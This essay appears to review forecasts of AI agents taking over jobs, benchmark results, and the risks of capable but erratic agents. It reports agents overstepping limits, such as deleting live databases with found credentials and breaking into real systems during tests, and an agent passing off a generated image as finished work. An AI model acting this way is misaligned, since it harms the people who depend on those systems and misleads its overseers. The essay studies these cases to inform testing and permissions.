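Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry's predictions were too optimistic. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He meant agents that a company could treat like employees or interns. He thought existing agents weren't intelligent enough for that, handled images and other media poorly, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them.

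A forecast for about 2035 can't have failed yet, but some of those obstacles have shrunk quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of using ordinary computer programs. In June 2026, according to the coding-tool vendor CodingFleet, Karpathy himself called Claude Fable 5 a step change, "especially on long difficult tasks." Agents' ability to learn on the job has improved far less.

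Karpathy also drew on his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, saying that each extra nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) took about as much work as the one before. If errors simply compound, METR's horizons can be converted into nines. When a horizon grows tenfold in a year, failures on tasks of a fixed length fall to about a tenth, which adds one nine. At that rate, an agent that was 90% reliable at some task would reach 99.99% in three years.

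By that arithmetic, a decade is too pessimistic. Karpathy could still be right if reliability improves more slowly in real workplaces than on METR's tasks, or if agents' inability to learn is the harder problem to solve.

### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 would bring it to a little under 20 hours, and raised her median guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would be less than about 15 hours.

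Seven weeks later she withdrew the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed over 100 hours on the sort of software tasks METR uses.

The newest models' horizon is about 40 hours, or a working week. That is at the top of the range Cotra thought likely in January, so her first forecast was too low. Her second looks too high, because if horizons double every 3.6 months, 40 hours in late November would become about 50 by the end of December and would reach 100 in April 2027.

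Neither verdict is certain, because METR changed its tasks in November and the measurement is rough. If the human times are off by as much as ErnestScribbler thinks possible, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The second forecast is still a useful warning, because after one surprising result, a careful forecaster who now works at METR went from forecasting too low to forecasting too high in less than two months.

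### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal.

OpenAI met the deadline by its own definition and its own assessment. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition describes peak ability, because a system could satisfy it by sometimes finishing a three-day task.

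A human intern would probably need less help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But human interns ask a lot of questions too. A bigger difference is that a human intern holds a role, if only for a summer, and gets better at it, which OpenAI's definition doesn't require. Interns learn how the team works, and by August someone can give them a vaguer assignment than in June.

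### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a direct test of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought 550 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and kept 240. The 240 include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

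An agent gets the client's brief and files and produces a finished piece of work. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version. The agent's work passes if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept it and that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. Evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

| Agent | Results published | Projects passed |
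|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

In the first tests, many failures had little to do with the difficulty of the work. About 18% of the agents' submissions contained corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. In one case, an agent submitted eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues thought many failures happened because agents couldn't check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a moving image or a 3D model.

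Some of the later improvement came from better conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours and over 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% with more time and software, so better models must account for much of the rise.

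In the mid-2026 results, the agents' pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a human needed for a project increased. This would count against the view that long work fails because errors compound if human hours tracked the number of steps an agent takes, but they may not on these projects. A person needs many hours to paint a detailed picture that a model can generate in seconds, while a model may be unable to transcribe a short piece of music.

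The results also show when it saves money to try an agent first and hire a freelancer if it fails. As with the earlier rule for saving time, the agent's chance of success must be greater than the cost of the attempt divided by the freelancer's price.

The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. If an agent spent its whole budget on a project of average price, Fable 5 would have to pass 24% of the time to be worth trying, and Opus 4.8 would have to pass 8% of the time. By that measure, Opus 4.8 just about broke even, but Fable 5, the stronger model, did not. With a $150 budget, Fable 5.2 would be well worth trying on the average project. It would not be worth trying on a $200 project, because it would need to pass 75% of the time.

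This leaves out the client's time. The evaluators took about 11 minutes to judge each submission, but they had a professional's version to compare it with. Without one, a client could easily miss a fault. GPT-5.5 once submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that an image generator had made, while the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. An AI judge wouldn't necessarily help. One built by the Center for AI Safety passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

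### From projects to roles

An agent with a 41.3% pass rate could do more or less than 41.3% of freelancers' jobs. If its successes are concentrated in a few types of project, it could do all the production work of some freelancers and none of the work of others. In the first tests the successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data visualisation, which suggests that some specialists are much more exposed than the average freelancer.

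Even an agent that passed every project would not have shown that it could hold a role. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also went back to freelancers to fill gaps in the instructions. These choices make sense for a benchmark, but they remove most of what separates a role from its tasks. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price and keep clients happy enough to come back.

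In February 2026, when the best score was 4%, Brand and Burnham wrote that high scores would not mean AI could replace whole digital professions. They expected people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers had begun to do. Scores have risen since then, but this hasn't tested their prediction. Testing it would require employers to report how their staff's work has changed.

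### Evidence of whole jobs handed over

The largest figure for lost jobs comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. It counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. By comparison, American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

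The figure could also be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, and one that quietly leaves posts empty won't be counted. A cut also doesn't mean that an agent took over someone's job. If ten people with agents can do the work of twelve, the company may dismiss two, but the other ten still do the parts of the job that the agents can't.

Companies have come closest to handing whole jobs to AI in customer service, and some have changed their minds. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant. That summer the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then apologised and reversed the decision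 within weeks. The staff's union said calls had been increasing, not falling.

Both reversals involved AI much weaker than today's, and companies that are happy with their decision have less reason to make news. The reversals show that some employers moved too soon, but they don't show how often this happens.

Studies of AI's effect on employment disagree. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare workers in jobs that were more and less exposed to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours across 11 exposed occupations. Their data ended in 2024, before companies had real AI agents.

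The American result fits the difference between tasks and roles fairly well, because junior staff do more of the bounded tasks and senior staff more often choose which tasks get done. But higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology may also have hurt young programmers, so the study can't show that AI caused the whole decline.

Many more people use AI than have handed work over to agents. Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 23% of organisations said they were expanding their use of agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% were doing so in any one department. The survey is a year old, so these figures may be out of date.

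OpenAI should be among the first companies to replace staff with agents, since it has the best access to them. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. A few spend far more, up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Agents in its research organisation now put in 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

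Agents do seem to have taken over one small part of a job there. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer researchers came in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Colleagues reported that agents were very good at this sort of troubleshooting, where the person with the problem brings it to the helper. The team continued, but moved on to other improvements.

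### Were forecasts too low on tasks and too early on roles?

| Forecast | Subject | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker | Role | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman's agents in the workforce | Role | End of 2025 | Too early, except in software |
| *AI 2027*'s 80% horizon | Tasks | Autumn 2026 | Two or three times too high |
| *AI 2027*'s cheap remote worker | Role | July 2027 | Not yet due |
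| Karpathy's decade of agents | Role | About 2035 | Not yet due |
| Cotra's 24 hours | Tasks | End of 2026 | Too low |
| Cotra's 100 hours | Tasks | End of 2026 | Probably too high |
| OpenAI's research intern | Tasks, despite its name | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |

These forecasts only partly support the common claim that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will take jobs. On tasks, one forecast was too low, two were too high and one was on time. Extending the trend of 2019 to 2025 would have given too low a figure, but forecasters who expected the trend to speed up often gave figures that were too high.

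Another exception is a forecast about bounded work. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This was too early for at least Google, one of the largest employers of programmers, where AI was still writing about half of the code that autumn.

There is less evidence on roles than the table suggests, because only Altman's forecast has reached its target date. An older case supports the same conclusion. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became very good at reading some kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists in 2025. Reading scans is only one part of the role, since radiologists also decide which scans to do, talk to other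 doctors and take responsibility for the result.

Two cases can't establish a rule, particularly as people remember bold forecasts better than dull ones. But forecasters may err in this direction because they see agents' best attempts and can easily imagine a job as a long series of them, and because some forecasters also sell agents.

### What forecasters expect now

The earliest forecasts put capable AI workers within two years. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the automated AI researcher it has planned for March 2028. That system would still work under human supervision, so it might not fill a whole role. The plan seems to assume that long work can be divided, since OpenAI's researchers already direct several agents at once. It may also require better judgment from agents, because high-level planning made up very little of their work there in August.

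METR's trend gives a similar date. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 5.6 doublings from 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach a 50% horizon of one working year in about July 2028. Treating this as the date for an AI employee assumes the compounding view, in which a job is a very long task and lower error rates will be enough to do it. *AI 2027* relies on similar reasoning, and the organisation behind it has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, according to Transformer.

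Aschenbrenner's case for 2027 is closest to the weaker form of the view that coherence is a separate capability. If models already have most of the intelligence a job needs, companies can add what is missing, such as training on long tasks and access to a firm's documents. The early Vending-Bench collapses have since disappeared, which counts in his favour.

Cotra takes the idea of dividing work furthest, though she expects it to work only in part. If she is right, AI agents will be able to complete many large software projects before they reach a one-year horizon. She was writing about projects and hasn't given a date for whole jobs.

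Patel and Karpathy expect a longer wait because they think agents can't learn on the job. In December 2025, Patel estimated that human-level learning would take five to ten years, which means it would arrive between 2030 and 2035. Karpathy estimated a decade, which would end at about the same time.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

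That is a much higher standard than the one for a drop-in remote worker. An agent could replace an average bookkeeper decades before AI could beat the best tenth of lawyers, therapists and diplomats, and a single occupation in which AI fell short would delay the date. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%.

Even so, the panel's forecast of a wait of more than 20 years is hard to reconcile with the idea that jobs are just long tasks. If the length of tasks agents can complete kept growing tenfold a year, it would be a thousand times today's within three years. Panel members may expect that growth to slow. If they don't, the best explanation for their dates is that they think agents lack judgment and the ability to learn, and won't gain either by succeeding at well-specified tasks.

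## The dangers of agents that are able but erratic

Companies already let agents spend money, write to customers and change live databases, though few agents could hold a whole job. An agent with these permissions can be dangerous because it steadily pursues a goal its owner never wanted, or because it works well on most days but does something senseless on others.

Research on AI risk has mostly concerned agents with the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) describes the standard example, in which the owner of a paperclip company asks a very powerful AI to maximise production, and it overthrows governments and covers the Earth in paperclip factories. This fear depends on a highly intelligent AI also being "supercoherent", meaning that everything it does serves one goal. But people often undermine their own plans, even though they are apparently the most intelligent animals.

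High peak ability makes an erratic agent more dangerous, because people give it authority after seeing it do well, whereas they would quickly remove an agent that always failed. Suppose an agent gets one refund in 200 badly wrong. An owner who watches it handle 20 refunds has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad mistakes. If the owner then gives it 100 refunds a day, it will make a bad mistake every two days on average.

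An agent's impressive work can also mislead its owner, because success at a hard task is much weaker evidence of competence at easier ones in an agent than in a person. An engineer who can rewrite a payment system can nearly always tell a test database from a live one, so managers reasonably infer the easier skill from the harder one.

A more able agent can also do more damage when it makes a mistake. If a weak agent misunderstood its task and tried to delete data it should have kept, it might fail to find the password or write the right command, but a strong agent would probably succeed.

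### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent. They ran models many times on the same tasks and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from run to run. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

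The formula is easiest to follow for a software test, which the agent's code either passes or fails. If the code passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is then simply p:

| Chance of passing | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
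| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

Across a whole set of software tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed test would pass if the agent did the task again.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

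Errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared different runs on the same question. Errors were much less consistent in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same. Length may not be the cause even in this comparison. A run may go on longer because something has already gone wrong, and on some questions a long argument can make several answers look plausible while a short argument supports only one.

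Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a slight effect in the opposite direction, making errors more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

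Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a bad goal. RobertM objected in a forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that this conclusion relies on two meanings of "incoherent". A model that almost never errs can score as highly incoherent, as the last row of the table shows, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. A powerful AI with a high incoherence score could therefore be very good at achieving its goals.

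RobertM also argued that bias can come from a lack of ability instead of a wrong goal. For example, the smallest models in the mathematical experiment were heavily biased because they couldn't follow the procedure. A fall in bias as models grow is therefore little evidence about whether their goals are improving.

One of the researchers accepted some of the criticism and suggested a narrower name, "cross-sample error-consistency". The team hadn't measured how often models err, or whether the errors within one run are related. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the link between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent and say their most robust finding is the effect of longer work.

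The narrower meaning matters a great deal for long-running agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in CEO-Bench varied enormously between runs, yet one run stayed coherent enough to make millions. Harmful conduct could likewise be rare across a thousand copies of an agent but persistent in the one copy where it occurs.

Averaging several answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to their number. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for most actions in the world, because an agent can't undo one attempt before making the next.

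### Harm through confusion

In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent found mismatched login details during a routine task in a test environment, and deleted a storage volume instead of asking for help. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that a single command removed the customer data and its backups, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

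According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent used an access token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised how much the token allowed. The company eventually recovered the data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed without checking, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

Amazon had a similar incident in December 2025. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reports that engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro change a customer-facing system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it.

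These two accounts of the Amazon incident conflict less than they seem to. Even if the agent made a bad choice, it could act on it only because a person had given it too much access. Amazon has since required a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which would help under either account.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and deleted it. Deleting everything and starting again is often a sensible fix in a test system, but here the agent had unrestricted rights to a live one, and backups restored only part of the data. The mistake was about a simple fact, as when early vending agents treated stock as delivered before it had arrived.

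In 2025, a vending agent running Claude Sonnet 4 started a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1. Andon Labs had given it control of stock, prices and suppliers. One customer asked for a thousand $50 credits at that price. The agent agreed to give $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell someone a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

The agent calculated that it had promised goods that would cost about $493,000 in return for $40. It noticed this only after someone asked whether the offer was affordable. It then wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, so most of the loss was never incurred.

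Some harm is much harder to find than a missing database. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of test runs, but it didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. A later search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

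These cases fall between the two dangers. The models were confused about where they were, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes their behavior to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, after the incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

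It is hard to say how often agents cause harm through confusion. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases where agents did damage with no attacker involved, but it sells protection against such damage, and its count doesn't show how often accidents happen relative to how much agents are used. People may also blame an agent for their own mistakes, or the reverse. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that a Swedish newspaper's sources said an agent had wiped a finished series. The broadcaster's programme director blamed human error and a failed backup.

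### Erratic conduct as a safeguard

Unsteadiness may also protect people to some extent. Whatever makes agents bad at running a shop for a year should also make them bad at carrying out a year-long fraud. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will complete a 500-step plan less than 1% of the time. It will probably also give itself away, for example by sending an email that contradicts the previous one.

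In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that earns its own money, pays for its own computers and keeps itself running without help. They name reliability over long periods as a central obstacle. Failed attempts cost money, so an unreliable agent may not earn enough to pay its bills.

The safeguard does little against harm that happens quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case that took less than two minutes. Neither required persistence, and a supervisor would have had little time to step in.

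Some harms also need only one success among many attempts. Suppose agents attempt a harmful action 50 times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

No firm would employ an agent that succeeded at its work 5% of the time. Its chance of doing even five tasks correctly in a row would be about one in three million. The risk of such harm therefore depends on pass@k, while an agent's usefulness in a job depends on something closer to pass^k:

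| Success rate on one attempt | At least one success in 50 | All 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 92% | almost 0% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 0.5% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 61% |

So an agent can become dangerous in this way long before it is reliable enough to be useful. The success rate of each attempt would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% to bring the 92% down to 5%.

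The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences. If every attempt fails for the same reason, 50 attempts are no better than one. Failures can also alert the agent's owner. If the agent makes its attempts one after another, and the owner notices one failure in five and stops the agent the first time, the chance of a success falls from 92% to 21%. Failed attempts are therefore worth investigating even when they do no damage.

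The safeguard should also weaken as agents become steadier. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the 500-step plan from under 1% to 61%, whether the plan is a fraud or a software project. Companies want steadier agents because steadier agents are worth more. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving rapidly at the kinds of work involved in AI research.

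Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models' abilities and inclinations could change suddenly as models get larger. If they did, a long record of clumsy, harmless misbehaviour would be a poor guide to how the next model will behave.

Scaffolds can also supply persistence. Notes and task lists let one agent continue another's work, whether or not that work is good. If an agent writes a wrong goal into its notes, each agent that takes over may pursue it, even if none of them could have kept it up alone. For now, agents' unsteadiness probably does protect against slow, complicated harms, but it would be unwise to rely on it for long.

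### Testing and permissions

A more reliable agent can still cause larger losses if its owner's trust grows faster than its reliability. Suppose an agent's rate of serious errors falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the owner responds by raising its spending limit from $100 to $5,000. If a serious error costs the full limit, the expected loss per decision rises from $1 to $5.

Tests therefore have to last long enough to catch rare failures. If an agent makes a serious error once in a thousand decisions, a test of 50 decisions will miss it about 95% of the time. A long test can also reveal problems that build up over time. Andon Labs found that some agents' language became more extreme as they exchanged messages with themselves and one another. When Andon Labs staff were slow to handle some refunds, an agent acting as chief executive wrote of a "nuclear" payment crisis and produced many useless notes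 and tasks.

Waiting for rare situations is slow, so testers should also create them. They could give an agent a password that doesn't work, a delivery that arrives late or a database with a misleading name, then record how often the agent stops to check or ask. The PocketOS agent might have failed such a test within an afternoon, without harming any customers.

A steady agent and an erratic one can have similar average results. Suppose one agent earns $100 every day, while another earns $150 on 99 days and loses $5,000 on the hundredth. They average $100 and $98.50 a day, but a small shop might not survive the second agent's bad day. Testers should publish the worst result along with the number of runs, because a disaster that happens in one run in a hundred has only a 5% chance of appearing in five runs and a 39% chance of appearing in 50.

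An owner can then widen an agent's permissions as its record grows. After n decisions without a serious error, the true error rate is probably no higher than about 3/n, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the owner can accept an average loss of a dollars per decision, the most that any one decision should put at risk is

L = a × n / 3

With an acceptable loss of $1 per decision, the limits would be:

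| Decisions without a serious error | Highest error rate the record allows | Most to risk on one decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $10 |
| 300 | 1% | $100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 |

The rule works only if the owner would have noticed an error. The count should start again when the firm changes the model, and perhaps when it changes the scaffold. Each kind of decision also needs its own count. An agent could handle 3,000 refunds without encountering a mismatched password, so its record with refunds is no reason to let it delete a database. For actions that nobody can undo, a firm would do better to require a person's approval and keep backups that the agent's credentials can't reach.
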